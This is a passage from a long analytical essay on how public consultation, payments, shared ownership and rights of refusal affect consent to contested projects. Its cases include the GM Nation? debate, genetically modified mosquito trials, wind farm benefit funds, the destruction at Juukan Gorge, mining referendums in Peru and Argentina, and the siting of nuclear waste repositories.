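Industry groups immediately objected that the results overrepresented people with strong views, and they were largely right, because anyone could attend a meeting or fill in a questionnaire. Rowe and colleagues, who evaluated the debate, commissioned a separate survey of 1,363 people chosen to represent the British population. Ipsos' *GM Food* shows that 36 percent of them opposed GM food, 13 percent supported it and 39 percent did neither. In the survey, 56 percent agreed that GM crops could benefit developing countries, compared with 13 percent of those who returned the questionnaires.

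On other points the volunteers were more typical. In the representative survey, 85 percent thought that too little was known about the long-term effects of GM food on health, compared with 93 percent in the questionnaires. The feedback also doesn't look like the work of an organized campaign, since the board checked 200 of the written comments and found only three that repeated the same text. The volunteers' answers were therefore a fairly good guide to how many people were uneasy about GM crops, but a poor guide to how many rejected them outright.

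The board had expected this problem and recruited 77 people, chosen to reflect the wider population, for ten closed groups. Each group met twice, and in the two weeks between meetings the participants read official materials, looked for information of their own and kept diaries. They began with less fixed opinions than the people in the open meetings. According to The Open University's *Achieving public dialogue*, they became more convinced of some benefits, especially medical ones, but also more worried about the risks and much less certain about long-term effects on health. They wanted to delay GM crops rather than abandon them.

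This is the best evidence from GM Nation? against the deficit model, because the organizers followed the same people as they learned more. It comes from only 77 people over two weeks, when GM food was already a heated public issue, so it does not show that information always hardens opinion. But it is hard to reconcile with the model's claim that people object only because they know too little.

The official report went further, stating as a general finding that people's attitudes harden the more they engage with the subject. The questionnaires cannot support this. People who had been to earlier GM meetings were the least likely to change their minds, probably because they had decided long before. Among those attending a GM meeting for the first time, about a third said that their views had changed a little or a lot, but the question did not record the direction of the change.

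Many participants suspected that the government had already decided. They thought the debate was "only a camouflage and its results would be ignored," according to the report's summary, quoted in FoodNavigator's *GM Nation?* (2003). Malcolm Grant, who chaired the board, recalled in a recording for The Open University having to answer this suspicion as he traveled around the country encouraging people to take part. The government had promised to listen but had never said what result would change its policy. In March 2003 the environment minister Michael Meacher told Parliament that the government would judge the debate by the opportunities it gave people to understand the issues better and reach their own judgment, according to Hansard (2003), the official record. By that measure, the debate could succeed without affecting policy. The board, however, included an impact on the government among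 its own signs of success.

On March 9, 2004, Margaret Beckett, the secretary of state responsible, told Parliament that Britain would agree in principle to the growing of one kind of GM maize, with conditions, and would oppose the GM beet and oilseed rape that farmers had grown in trials. She based the decision on how the crops had affected farmland wildlife in those trials. An opposition member asked what the point of the debate had been if the government now ignored it. Beckett answered that the advisory commission had never intended the debate as a referendum (Hansard, 2004).

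The debate had allowed people to raise profit, corporate power and the future of farming, but the decision was based on the crops' effects on birds, weeds and insects. Wildlife trials could not address the concern that a few companies would end up controlling the food supply. Rowe and colleagues judged that the debate had only a minor influence on policy. Beckett did point out that people had asked for strong regulation, labeling and rules to keep GM and ordinary crops apart, and said the government's plans would provide them.

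Three weeks later Bayer CropScience, the only company with permission to grow GM maize in Britain, gave up its plans. CORDIS's *Bayer decides against GM crop cultivation in the UK* reported that the company blamed conditions whose details the government had not yet settled. Public caution may have contributed to those conditions, and so indirectly to the outcome most questionnaire respondents wanted. But Bayer made the final decision, on commercial grounds.

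### Engineered mosquitoes

The British company Oxitec engineers male *Aedes aegypti* mosquitoes, the species that spreads dengue and Zika, so that their offspring die young. In August 2016 the US Food and Drug Administration approved a trial in Key Haven, a small community in the Florida Keys. Many residents of the Keys objected. According to the O'Neill Institute's *Genetically modified mosquitoes the key to eliminating Zika*, the local mosquito control district therefore held two nonbinding votes on the trial that November, one in Key Haven and one in all of Monroe County.

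Key Haven voted against the trial by 65 to 35 percent, while the county voted for it by 58 to 42 percent. About 40,500 people voted in the county and 643 in Key Haven (Science & Enterprise, 2016). The results conflict only if both electorates had an equal claim to decide. The whole county stood to gain from fewer disease-carrying mosquitoes, but only Key Haven would have hosted the trial.

The ballot question favored the trial. As quoted in ContagionLive's *Election Results Show Split on Using GMO-mosquitoes in Florida*, it described the trial's purpose as "to suppress an invasive mosquito that carries mosquito-borne diseases" and mentioned no risk or uncertainty. Supporters also put up signs and sent mailers, according to the local public radio station WLRN (2016). Despite the wording and the campaign, the people closest to the proposed site voted against the trial.

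Most of the mosquito board's five members had promised to follow the public vote, Scientific American reported, but this became harder when the vote produced two conflicting results. Later that month they approved a contract with Oxitec by three votes to two, according to Gov1's *Florida Voters Move GMO Mosquitoes Trial, Zika Solve Forward*, and the search for a site moved away from Key Haven. The Environmental Protection Agency then took over regulation of the mosquitoes, and in 2020 it issued an experimental permit for a newer Oxitec strain in which only the female offspring die. The mosquito board also approved the trial that August, and in spring 2021 Oxitec began releases on three other islands, Cudjoe Key, Ramrod Key and Vaca Key.

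Key Haven's refusal therefore counted, although the law did not require it to. It is less clear whether people on the other islands consented. The board's chairman said that only two precincts in the county had voted against the trial, so most of the new sites had probably voted yes. But those residents had voted more than four years earlier on a question about the whole county, when Oxitec planned to use a different strain, and they did not get a later vote of their own.

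Target Malaria, a research consortium funded mainly by the Gates Foundation, is working to develop mosquitoes that could reduce malaria by spreading a genetic change through a wild population. Its researchers in Burkina Faso began by planning a release of sterile males, which would not spread any change or protect anyone from the disease. Before the release, the team sought agreement from the village of Bana as a community, because individual households can't opt out of a mosquito release. It also sought individual consent from people who took part in the research, such as those who let it collect mosquitoes in their homes. The team released several thousand of the sterile males in July 2019.

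A community agreement of this kind is more demanding for a company or research team than a public meeting, because the team needs an answer before it can go ahead. But elders and officials may agree on behalf of villagers who would not. And a future mosquito designed to spread would cross village boundaries, affecting far more people than live in any one community.

In August 2025 the project released another strain, again not designed to spread, in the village of Souroukoudingan, with permission from the national authorities. Within two weeks the military government had halted all of Target Malaria's work in the country. Activist groups in Burkina Faso had campaigned against the project for years. The government was unelected and did not ask the villagers, so the halt does not show that they had changed their minds or that the country as a whole wanted the work stopped. A village's agreement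 can make a release fairer to the people who live there, but the researchers still cannot continue if the state withdraws its permission.

### When persuasion is fair

Companies have a right to argue their case. They often know more about a product than anyone else, and people cannot give informed consent if the company keeps quiet. Some public fears are mistaken. Beckett told Parliament that people worried about GM crops breeding with wild relatives, but maize has no wild relatives in Britain. The government's science review had found no verified harm to health after people and animals had eaten GM products for seven years. In Florida, anyone who feared bites from the released mosquitoes could have learned that they were males, which don't bite.

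Opponents persuade people too. CropGen, a group funded by the biotechnology industry, complained that anti-GM organizations had arranged and chaired many of the GM Nation? meetings. An audience is no better informed if a company has to stay silent while its critics run the meeting.

Correcting a false belief may remove an objection, but people often object for a different reason. A farmer can accept everything that scientists say about GM maize and still not want to depend on one company for seed. The deficit model fails here because more information about safety does not answer an objection to the company's power. A company that keeps returning to safety may win every factual argument without resolving the disagreement.

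In a fair consultation, people can understand the case for a project and still say no, and the organizer treats that refusal as a legitimate result that can change or stop the project. Consultation becomes persuasion once the organizer treats refusal as a sign that people need more explanation.

Outsiders can judge an organizer's intentions by what the organizer does. Rowe and colleagues used criteria from earlier research, including whether the public is involved early, whether someone independent runs the process, whether participants have the resources they need, and whether the result has a genuine effect on policy. The most revealing evidence is what the organizer commits to beforehand. An organizer who means to listen can say which decisions are still open and what would change if the public refused, and can let critics help write the background material. Afterward, the organizer can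 publish the objections with an answer to each, and measure whether people understood the issue and felt heard rather than whether they became more favorable.

Monsanto's advertisements were openly persuasive. Readers knew who was paying and could discount the claims accordingly, and a regulator could check them. GM Nation? was not designed to win people over, and its board published results that were unwelcome to the industry. The debate's weakness was that the government had never said what would change if the public said no. A company's own consultation can be harder to judge than either, because the company often chooses the question, writes the background material, runs the meetings and reports what people said. Participants may reasonably think they are helping to make a decision when the company is testing how best to explain one it has already made.

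## What payments and shared benefits do to agreement

If a family objects to a wind farm because it will lose its view, and already believes everything the developer says, more information does not help. Economists' simple answer is that the people who gain from a project should pay the people who lose.

### The economic case

A power line may serve millions of people, but the few who live beside it have to look at the pylons and may see their house prices fall. Suppose a new line is worth €50 million to a country's electricity users and does €5,000 worth of harm to each of the 1,000 households along its route. The users gain far more than the households lose, but every household has a reason to fight the line. If the users pay each household €6,000, each household is €1,000 better off and has a reason to agree, while the users still gain €44 million.

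*Best Practices for Improving Public Acceptance of Energy Infrastructure*, by Cohen, Reichl and Schmidthaler, defines a project as socially accepted when its good and bad effects together leave every person at least as well off as before. Acceptance in this sense doesn't depend on what residents do, so a family could march against a pylon and still count as accepting it if the payment covered its losses. The paper also lists unfair procedure among the bad effects, which implies that enough money could make up for never having asked people. The definition helps work out what a developer owes the neighbors, but it doesn't show whether they agreed to the project.

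The payment people will accept also depends on how badly they need the money. A poor town will usually settle for less than a rich one, so a government that looks for the cheapest willing host for its waste will tend to find a poor town. The town's agreement may be sincere, but it would have refused if it had been richer.

### The Swiss nuclear waste survey

In 1993, while Switzerland was looking for a place to store radioactive waste, the economists Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee asked 305 residents of a possible host area whether they would permit a nuclear waste repository in their community, and 50.8 percent said yes. When they repeated the question and added that the Swiss parliament would compensate every resident of the host community, support fell to 24.6 percent. The offers ranged from $2,175 to $6,525 per person per year.

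The size of the offer made no difference. When the researchers raised it to as much as $8,700 for those who had refused, only one person accepted. In a separate survey of 206 residents, agreement fell less steeply, from 41.0 to 27.4 percent, according to Solving for Pattern's *Crowding-out* (2013).

Frey and Oberholzer-Gee published the results in 1997 as *The Cost of Price Incentives*. They argued that money had displaced civic duty, an effect economists call motivation crowding-out. Many residents had been willing to take the waste because it had to go somewhere, but the offer of payment turned the request into a sale, which they didn't want to make.

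Simora, Frondel and Vance (2018), in *Does Financial Compensation Increase the Acceptance of Power Lines*, set out the argument as a formula, following Frey and Oberholzer-Gee. A resident chooses the level of support, *s*, that gives the highest value of

*u(s) = p(s)(b − e + r) + m(s, r) − c(s)*

Here *p(s)* is the chance that the project goes ahead, which rises with support. The resident's benefit from the project is *b*, the harm is *e* and the payment is *r*. The term *m(s, r)* is intrinsic motivation, such as the satisfaction of doing one's part, and *c(s)* is the effort of voting or going to meetings.

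A payment makes the project more valuable to the resident, which raises support, but it may also make supporting the project feel less like a good deed. Support rises only if *p<sub>s</sub> + m<sub>sr</sub>* is greater than zero, where *p<sub>s</sub>* is how much a little more support raises the project's chances and *m<sub>sr</sub>* is how much the payment changes the moral satisfaction of giving that support. If the payment crowds out moral satisfaction, *m<sub>sr</sub>* is negative, and if it outweighs *p<sub>s</sub>*, paying people lowers support.

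The order of the Swiss questions may have exaggerated the effect. Everyone first answered a question that offered no money. Someone who has just agreed out of duty may then find an offer of payment insulting, or wonder why the government is suddenly offering it. A town that heard about the repository and the payment together might react differently.

### Later tests and other explanations

Simora and colleagues avoided this problem by giving different people different offers. They asked about 7,000 German households to imagine a referendum on a new overhead power line in their immediate vicinity. One group heard nothing about money. A second group learned that their community would receive a yearly payment per household, which it had to spend on nature and landscape protection. A third group learned that the payment would go directly to each household.

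| Yearly payment per household | Voted for the line: money to the community | Voted for the line: money to the household |
|---|---|---|
| None (same group in both columns) | 66.8% | 66.8% |
| €100 | 64.7% | 62.0% |
| €250 | 64.6% | 61.4% |
| €500 | 67.7% | 64.4% |

Only the household payments of €100 and €250 had a statistically significant effect, lowering the yes vote by about five percentage points. The drop was far smaller than in Switzerland, and most people in every group voted yes. When the researchers left out city residents, who are unlikely to get a power line next door, no payment had a significant effect. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that payments reduce support, but it doesn't suggest that payments of this size increase it.

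Payment may also put residents off by leading them to suspect, reasonably, that the company knows of a danger. Of those who refused the German offers, 37 percent said that the compensation pointed to negative consequences, and only 10 percent said it was too low. They were choosing from a list, though, which may have given some of them the idea. They also cited negative consequences about equally often whether the money went to the community or to the household, yet only household payments clearly lowered support in the vote. Suspicion alone therefore doesn't explain the result.

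More direct evidence comes from a different setting, payments to research participants. Cryder, London and colleagues (2010), in *Informative inducement*, found that when a study paid more, people judged it to be riskier and spent longer reading about its risks. If residents respond the same way, an offer could lower acceptance while improving consent, because people would look more closely at what they were agreeing to.

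Payments may do little to win agreement if people distrust whoever will run the site. *Public Attitudes toward Siting a High-Level Nuclear Waste Repository in Nevada* (Kunreuther, Easterling and colleagues, 1990) reports a survey of 1,001 Nevadans about the planned repository at Yucca Mountain. An annual payment did not significantly reduce opposition. People's willingness to accept the repository depended on how serious they thought the risk to future generations was and whether they trusted the Department of Energy to manage the site safely.

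Other studies have found that payment helps. In *Nuclear waste in my backyard*, Bonev, Emmenegger and colleagues (2022) ran a randomized experiment and found that economic incentives reduced free riding, which here means wanting nuclear power but leaving the waste to someone else. The arrangement they tested would have given people a vote in a local referendum as well as the payment. Simora and colleagues cite a 2016 study of the European Union in which payments to communities slightly raised acceptance of power lines in most countries but lowered it in Germany.

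In a 2023 survey, 71 percent of Swiss respondents agreed that the region hosting the country's planned radioactive waste repository should get a reward, as long as it was not excessive, according to gfs.bern's *Proposed deep repository for radioactive waste currently enjoys majority acceptance*. But most respondents were judging what another region deserved, which is easier than deciding whether to accept the waste in their own.

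The halving in the 1993 survey is a striking result, but it comes from one place and won't necessarily occur elsewhere. Together, these studies suggest that it is hard to predict how a payment will affect agreement without knowing how people understand the payment.

### When a wind farm fund looks like a bribe

Wind developers in Britain commonly set up community benefit funds, which pay for things like sports clubs or lower energy bills near the turbines. Newspapers and local opponents have often called these funds bribes. A 2014 experiment in England found that telling people about a fund raised their support for an offshore wind farm, but not if they also read that some people saw the fund as a bribe.

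Walker, Russel and Kurz (2017), in *Community benefits or community bribes*, looked for a way around this. They sent questionnaires about an imaginary offshore wind farm to 1,750 households in Torbay, on England's south coast, and got 229 usable replies. A control group read nothing about money. Everyone else read about a fund and the accusation of bribery. Some of them were told that government policy required the fund, and others that developers paid voluntarily.

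Average support was 4.15 in the control group, 4.00 to 4.50 in the groups with a voluntary fund, and 4.74 to 5.12 in the groups with a required one. Support in the voluntary-fund groups did not differ significantly from the control group. Some participants also read a developer's denial that the fund was a bribe, or an admission that some people would inevitably see it as one. Neither statement significantly changed support.

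Walker and colleagues had expected a compulsory fund to seem less like a bribe, but this did not explain the extra support. People expected to gain more personally from the wind farm when the fund was compulsory, perhaps because they were more confident that the money would arrive. The size of the effect is uncertain because the response rate was 13 percent and each group had only about 30 people.

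In *Benefits or bribes*, Breakey, Bossi and colleagues (2025) try to determine whether a fund really is a bribe. They define a bribe as a benefit that leads people to violate a duty attached to their role. They argue that residents have such a duty because citizens should weigh a project's effects on the environment and on other people. If residents are worried about migrating seabirds and the developer offers a new football field, the field does nothing for the birds. But residents are also right to take money into account, since a wind farm that shares its profits is fairer than one that doesn't. Breakey and colleagues therefore treat bribery as a matter of degree.

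Their definition is hard for an outsider to apply, because two people can vote yes for the same £500 when only one of them has stopped thinking about the birds. Timing and control are easier to observe. At Glenburg in Scotland, the national government overruled the local authorities' rejection of a wind farm. The developer then offered £48,000 a year (£2,000 for each of its 24 megawatts) without consulting the community, and capped additional sponsorship at £1,000 per local project. The amount was normal for the industry, but residents saw it as an attempt to buy their support, and acceptance did not rise. Breakey and colleagues think the residents were right to call it a bribe.

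Developers in the United States made a similar offer after opposition had formed. Grist's *Can cash payments wind over wind farm opponents* (2011) reported that they had offered about 200 residents $10,000 each over 20 years, or $500 a year. The wind farm had official status as a "community-based" project, although it belonged to a company owned by the Texas oilman T. Boone Pickens.

Breakey and colleagues recommend discussing benefits alongside the environmental evidence, so that residents don't hear about money first or see it as consolation after someone has chosen the site. They also suggest having an independent body run the fund. These are sensible inferences from cases like Glenburg, but a single failed offer is not enough evidence to conclude that the same money would have worked if offered earlier.

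### Compensation, shared gains and silence

When a developer pays a household that can hear the turbines for the value its home has lost, the payment is compensation for harm. The developer owes it even if the household voted against the wind farm and still hates it. Cowell, Bristow and Munday (2012), in *Wind energy and justice for disadvantaged communities*, make this point about benefit funds, which they see as a matter of justice and not only a way to win acceptance. A payment may therefore be right even if it changes nobody's mind.

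A developer that pays everyone in the district because its turbines stand on common land is sharing its gains. Residents don't need to have suffered a loss to receive this money, and it makes sense for the amount to rise when the company does well.

Money can also buy silence, and critics of benefit funds have called such payments "shut up candy." The best test is whether recipients lose the money if they object. Some contracts explicitly include this condition, but a sports club that has to apply to the developer for a grant every year may keep quiet even without such a contract.

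A single fund can serve more than one of these purposes. Breakey and colleagues warn that when a developer spreads money widely before compensating the worst-affected households, those households have a harder time finding allies. Villagers who have just received a new playground, for example, have little reason to listen to their neighbours' complaints about noise. Breakey and colleagues therefore want developers to deal with serious harm first.

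### When residents own a share

People with a share in a wind farm receive part of its profits and may have a say in how it operates. Macdonald, Glass and Creamer (2017) point to evidence that community ownership increases acceptance, including a 2010 study by Charles Warren and Malcolm McFadyen. That study compared residents of the Scottish island of Gigha, who own their turbines together, with people in nearby Kintyre, where companies own the wind farms. The islanders were more positive about wind power.

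This looks better than the record of voluntary funds, but Gigha's residents had chosen to put up turbines, so some of their enthusiasm probably came before they owned them. Owners also tend to be involved in planning early, which may matter as much as the income. Froese (2017), in *Community involvement means more support for new wind developments, finds Canadian study*, describes research that links local support to both involvement and direct benefits, so it is hard to attribute the support to either one alone.

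An experiment can separate ownership from involvement, though only for hypothetical projects. Skogen's *Public Acceptance of Wind Power in Norway* describes a survey in Norway, Britain, France and Germany that varied whether local, state, private national or foreign owners would build new energy projects. Norwegians tended to oppose foreign ownership more than respondents in the other countries did, partly because of a wider distrust of European integration. People evidently care who owns a project even when they aren't offered a share in it.

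Macdonald and colleagues note that full community ownership also brings considerable risk and takes a lot of money and volunteers' time. If residents have to buy their shares, those with no savings may get nothing even though they live beside the turbines.

### The same sum offered in three ways

Suppose a company plans a wind farm beside a village of 400 households and sets aside £2 million for them over 20 years. That comes to £250 per household a year.

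The company could announce the money and publish independent studies of noise and wildlife before the vote, and promise to drop the plan if the village votes no. A yes vote would then show that most voters prefer the wind farm with the money to no wind farm. They might not like the turbines, and some might have refused without the £250, but they would have consented to the whole deal, unlike those who voted no.

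If the company waits until it has its permit to offer the £250, residents can choose only between turbines with the money and turbines without it, so even those who strongly oppose the wind farm have a reason to accept. All 400 households could take the money, and the company would be no closer to knowing how many of them wanted the wind farm.

The company could also give the village a share in the wind farm that it expects to bring in the same £100,000 a year, though the actual income would depend on the wind and the price of electricity. If the villagers could refuse the project, saw the accounts and chose the share over a fixed payment, their choice would show some confidence in the wind farm as well as consent to it. Their support five years later would be harder to interpret, because a resident kept awake by the noise would know, as would the neighbors, that stopping the turbines at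 night would cost the whole village money.

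## What a right to refuse changes

In the wind farm example, the company learned something from the villagers' answer only if they could have turned the project down. Most people who live near a planned mine or power line have no right to refuse it. They can object, sue over the permit or vote for a different council, but somebody else makes the decision. Indigenous peoples have a stronger claim under international law, and a few countries let towns refuse to host nuclear waste.

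### Free, prior and informed consent

The International Labour Organization, a UN agency, adopted Convention 169 in 1989. Governments that ratify it must consult Indigenous and tribal peoples in good faith and aim for their agreement or consent, but can generally go ahead without it. Only 24 countries have ratified the convention.

The UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, adopted by the General Assembly in 2007, sets a higher standard. Governments should consult Indigenous peoples in order to obtain their consent before approving projects that affect their land. Without consent, governments may not relocate Indigenous peoples or allow anyone to store hazardous materials on Indigenous land. However, the declaration is not a treaty, and its force in court varies by country.

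The UN Expert Mechanism on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples' *Free, prior and informed consent* (2018) explains what each part of the standard requires:

- Free: nobody threatens or manipulates the community, which chooses its own representatives and helps decide how the consultation will run.
- Prior: talks begin while the design is still open, and people have time to reach a decision in their own way.
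- Informed: people get accurate information that they can understand, including whether the effects are reversible, and enough money and expertise to check technical claims.
- Consent: the community explicitly agrees, and it can also say no or propose something else. Consent must be "ongoing," with set occasions for reviewing it, and a general yes that leaves out later phases of the project doesn't count.

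The right belongs to the community as a whole. A family that opposes a mine cannot block it alone and has to rely on the community's own way of settling disagreements.

Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United States voted against the declaration in 2007, partly because they feared it would give Indigenous peoples a veto. All four later endorsed it, but the dispute continues. The Expert Mechanism thinks that arguing about a "veto" undermines the idea of consent. In its view, a project needs consent if it is likely to affect people's lives, land or resources significantly and directly. A state that wants to override a refusal must prove that doing so is necessary and proportionate for protecting human rights in society as a whole, and profit and public revenue are not sufficient reasons.

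This comes very close to a veto over an ordinary commercial mine, even if experts prefer another term. It leaves the government some room when the whole country needs a project. The Supreme Court of Canada took a similar approach in 2014, in a case brought by the Tsilhqot'in Nation of British Columbia. Where an Indigenous group has proved its title to land, the government can override a refusal only for a compelling public purpose, and not if doing so would substantially deprive future generations of the land.

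A refusal has less effect if a court can treat participation in a consultation as agreement. The Expert Mechanism criticizes a Norwegian case in which the Supreme Court cited the Sami Parliament's participation as support for a state decision, although the two sides had not reached agreement. People who expect this may reasonably stay away from later consultations.

Companies have their own reasons for avoiding the word "consent," since a community's refusal could block a project. In Carnegie Council's *Corporate Social License and Community Consent* (2008), Keith Slack of the charity Oxfam America observed that corporations rarely accept that a social license means staying out of places where people oppose them. A mining company can't move a gold deposit elsewhere. Slack argued that asking early would still benefit companies, citing a mine near Cajamarca, Peru, whose owner gave up a planned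 expansion in 2004 after weeks of protest. But if the residents had refused at the start, the company would have lost the same gold and saved only the cost of the dispute.

### Juukan Gorge

On May 24, 2020, the mining company Rio Tinto set off a blast at Juukan Gorge in Western Australia to extend an iron ore mine. The blast destroyed one ancient rock shelter, which people had used over some 46,000 years, and damaged another. The traditional owners, the Puutu Kunti Kurrama and Pinikura peoples (PKKP), believe that the spirits of their relatives rest in the gorge.

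The blast was legal. Under section 18 of the state's Aboriginal Heritage Act, a minister could permit a company to damage a heritage site. This permission was officially called "consent," but traditional owners could not appeal. Rio Tinto received it in December 2013.

The company had considered four designs for the pit, and only one required destroying the shelters. It chose that one to reach more ore, and there is no evidence that it showed the PKKP the other three, according to *Never Again* (2020), the interim report of a parliamentary inquiry by the Joint Standing Committee on Northern Australia.

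The PKKP had also signed away much of their freedom to object. The Joint Standing Committee on Northern Australia's *A Way Forward* (2021), the inquiry's final report, describes a 740-page agreement and a further 330-page deed. The agreements prevented the PKKP from opposing Rio Tinto's projects. Before asking the federal government to protect a site, they had to give the company 30 business days' notice and get its permission. Donna Meyer, a PKKP director, remembered their representatives telling them that they couldn't even raise concerns with Rio Tinto.

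In 2014, after the minister had given permission, archaeologists excavated the shelters to save what they could. They found thousands of objects, including part of a 4,000-year-old belt of human hair that genetic tests linked to today's PKKP. In their report, which Rio Tinto paid for, they described the main shelter as having "the highest archaeological significance in Australia."

None of this reopened the decision. The law had no procedure for withdrawing the minister's permission when new evidence appeared, and Rio Tinto did not go back to the PKKP to discuss what the findings meant. Because the company had permission to mine there, it had stopped listing the shelters as heritage sites in its planning system, so the staff who planned the blast got no warning. Rio Tinto's board later conceded that the company should have talked to the PKKP more explicitly about their "ongoing consent."

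On May 15, 2020, the PKKP learned that the blast was due in two days. Rio Tinto told them that all the blast holes already contained explosives. In fact, workers had loaded only 226 of 382, and they kept loading. Four days later the PKKP's corporation told its lawyers to seek emergency protection from the federal government. Rio Tinto's lawyers replied that the agreement did not allow this. The explosives could not safely stay in the ground for 30 business days anyway. Rio Tinto removed seven charges, but only to protect three other sites that it had no permission to damage.

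The two sides disagree about what the PKKP knew. Rio Tinto says it openly discussed the loss of the shelters with them for years. The PKKP say maps showed the shelters outside the pit, and that a mine manager told their heritage adviser in October 2019 that the shelters were safe, which Rio Tinto denies. The inquiry also found that the PKKP's own representatives and lawyers had let them down. For example, Rio Tinto had sent the draft application for the section 18 permit to the organization that used to represent them, which did not pass it on.

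Even if Rio Tinto is right about what the PKKP knew, their silence is poor evidence of consent. The company told the inquiry that its records did not reveal "any significant dissent or opposition," but it had a contract that restricted dissent.

Three senior executives lost their jobs after the Juukan Gorge blast. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Juukan Gorge inquiry calls for overhaul of Australia’s ‘grossly inadequate’ Aboriginal heritage* (2021) reported that the inquiry wanted traditional owners to have a "right to withhold consent." Western Australia brought in a new heritage law in 2023 but repealed it within months and returned to an amended version of the old one. Companies must now report important new information about a site, and the minister can reconsider, but traditional owners still have no veto. At the fifth anniversary of the blast, the Minerals Council of Australia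 was still calling on the federal government to lead national reform.

Burchell Hayes, a PKKP leader whose grandfather gave the gorge its name, puts less faith in law. When the PKKP signed a new agreement with Rio Tinto, 14 years after the first, he said that "relationships, not regulation" would protect their heritage, according to PKKP Aboriginal Corporation's *PKKP and Rio Tinto Sign Landmark Agreement*. He has more experience of this than legislators do, and a company that wants to avoid a site will do more than the law can force it to. But relationships depend on particular people, so they can be lost in a restructuring that a legal right would survive. Former Rio Tinto advisers told the inquiry that when the company restructured in 2016, it lost experienced heritage staff and put public relations people in charge of dealing with communities.

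### Two towns that voted no

Tambogrande, a farming town in northern Peru, and Esquel, in Argentine Patagonia, each held a vote on a mine, though neither had a special right to refuse one.

The Canadian company Manhattan Minerals planned an open-pit mine at Tambogrande that would probably have displaced more than half of the town's 16,000 people. Residents also feared for the river that watered their mangoes and limes, according to The Northern Miner's *Locals shoot down Tambo Grande plan*. In February 2001 protesters burned the company's offices, and a month later a gunman killed Godofredo García Baca, a leader of the opposition.

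The Washington Times reported that the national government agreed to sponsor a referendum and then pulled out, so the municipality held it alone. On June 2, 2002, 27,015 people voted on whether to allow mining in the district's town and farming areas. Participedia, an online collection of case studies on public participation, puts turnout at 73 percent, with 94 percent of voters against mining and 2 percent for it. The rest cast blank or spoiled ballots.

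The company and the government said the vote had no legal force. Manhattan's chief executive called it a ploy by anti-globalization activists, according to a press report reproduced by Mines and Communities. Activists from elsewhere helped, but they could hardly have produced 25,000 votes against the mine in a district with 37,000 voters. Because turnout was high, the vote also avoided the main weakness of the GM Nation? questionnaires, which mostly attracted people with strong views.

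The project ended in December 2003, when the government told Manhattan that it had not met the financial conditions of its contract. The vote may have frightened off investors, but the government never accepted that residents had the right to decide.

The American company Meridian Gold had paid $320 million for the rights to a gold deposit less than five miles from Esquel, a town of about 30,000. The governor, the mayor and the chamber of commerce all backed the mine, according to *Gold Lacks Luster In Argentine Town* (Lindsay, 2003). Residents formed an assembly to oppose it. *Call for Cyanide Ban in Patagonia* (Tucker, 2003) reported that in February 2003 the town council banned cyanide, which mines use to extract gold, and called a referendum.

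On March 23, 11,046 people voted against the mine and 2,561 for it, on a turnout of 75 percent. According to *El plebiscito en Esquel*, the vote was not binding, although Freie Universität Berlin's *Popular consultations concerning mining in Latin America* (2018) lists it as binding. Its legal status mattered little in practice, because the politicians who had supported the mine felt obliged to respect the result. But Meridian refused to give up its claim, the campaign group World Rainforest Movement reported, and later unsuccessfully challenged a new provincial ban on open-pit mining and cyanide. In 2021 the province passed a law allowing mining in another area, but after large protests it repealed the law within a week. Nobody has built the mine at Esquel.

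The two towns gave nearly the same answer, but the politicians closest to Esquel had to face its voters again, while officials in Lima could more easily ignore a farming district in the north. Even an overwhelming vote may not stop a mine. In Sipacapa, Guatemala, more than 95 percent of voters rejected mining in 2005, but the Marlin gold mine began production that year and operated until 2017.

Walter and Urkidi counted 68 local votes on metal mining in Latin America between 2002 and 2012, all of which showed strong opposition. Environmental movements organized the votes, usually with help from local governments, and had little reason to hold one where most people wanted the mine, so the results do not show that communities always refuse. The votes included some people whom official elections miss. In 32 of the 57 Guatemalan votes, residents could take part without being on the electoral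 register, which allowed more women to vote because fewer women than men had identity papers.

### Nuclear waste with and without a way out

Radioactive waste from power plants has to go somewhere, so it is a harder test of a right to refuse than a gold mine. Several governments began by choosing a site themselves. In 1987 the US Congress named Yucca Mountain in Nevada as the only candidate for a national repository. Nevada used its legal right to object in 2002, but Congress overrode the objection by majority vote. The state kept fighting in court and in Congress, and no waste has gone to Yucca Mountain.

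In Sweden, test drilling in the early 1980s also led to protests, and at Almunge the police had to remove demonstrators. In 1992 SKB, the company responsible for the waste and owned by the nuclear power industry, instead invited municipalities to volunteer for an initial study. Two northern municipalities, Storuman and Malå, took part and then voted against going further. The votes were only advisory, but SKB left both places.

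SKB later turned to municipalities that already had nuclear plants nearby. Swedish law lets a municipal council veto a repository, but the government can override the veto if the project is of the greatest national importance and no better site is available. Municipalities could also use money from the national nuclear waste fund to hire their own experts. In 2009 SKB chose Forsmark, in the municipality of Östhammar, over a site in Oskarshamn. The Östhammar council approved the repository in 2020, the national government approved it in 2022, and construction began in 2025.

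Canada's Nuclear Waste Management Organization, which the country's nuclear companies set up, began searching for a nuclear waste site in 2010. Twenty-two communities came forward, and any of them could leave at any time before signing a final agreement. By 2024 two areas remained, both in Ontario. That November the organization chose the northwestern one, with the township of Ignace and the Wabigoon Lake Ojibway Nation, a First Nation, as hosts. Ignace will receive about C$170 million over some 80 years. South Bruce, the municipality in the other area, would have received C$418 million over 138 years.

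In England, the government invited volunteers in 2008, and only councils in Cumbria, where the Sellafield nuclear site holds most of Britain's waste, came forward. Two borough councils and the county council all had to agree before the search could move to its next stage. In a 2012 poll, 53 percent of Cumbrians favored continuing, as did 68 percent in Copeland, the borough that includes Sellafield. In January 2013 both boroughs voted to continue, but the county voted against it, which ended the process.

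| Place | Who voted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Storuman, Sweden (1995) | Residents | 71% against further study |
| Malå, Sweden (1997) | Residents | 54% against further study |
| Copeland, England (2013) | Council executive | 6–1 for continuing |
| Allerdale, England (2013) | Council executive | 5–2 for continuing |
| Cumbria, England (2013) | County cabinet | 7–3 against continuing |
| Östhammar, Sweden (2020) | Municipal council | 38–7 for the repository |
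| Ignace, Canada (2024) | Residents, in a community poll | 77% for continuing |
| South Bruce, Canada (2024) | Residents | 51% for hosting |
| Wabigoon Lake Ojibway Nation, Canada (2024) | Members | In favor of detailed study of the site |

A right to withdraw helped the search in Sweden and Canada because a town could learn more without committing itself. It does not guarantee a site, as England shows. One reason the Cumbrian cabinet gave for refusing was that the right to withdraw later was not yet in law. Some of its members might have agreed to more research if they had been sure they could still say no afterward. A weak right can therefore lead people to refuse early, while refusing is still easy.

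The comparison is limited because residents had had a nuclear plant in Östhammar since 1980, and many knew people who worked there. The result might have been different in a farming district with no nuclear jobs, even with the same veto.

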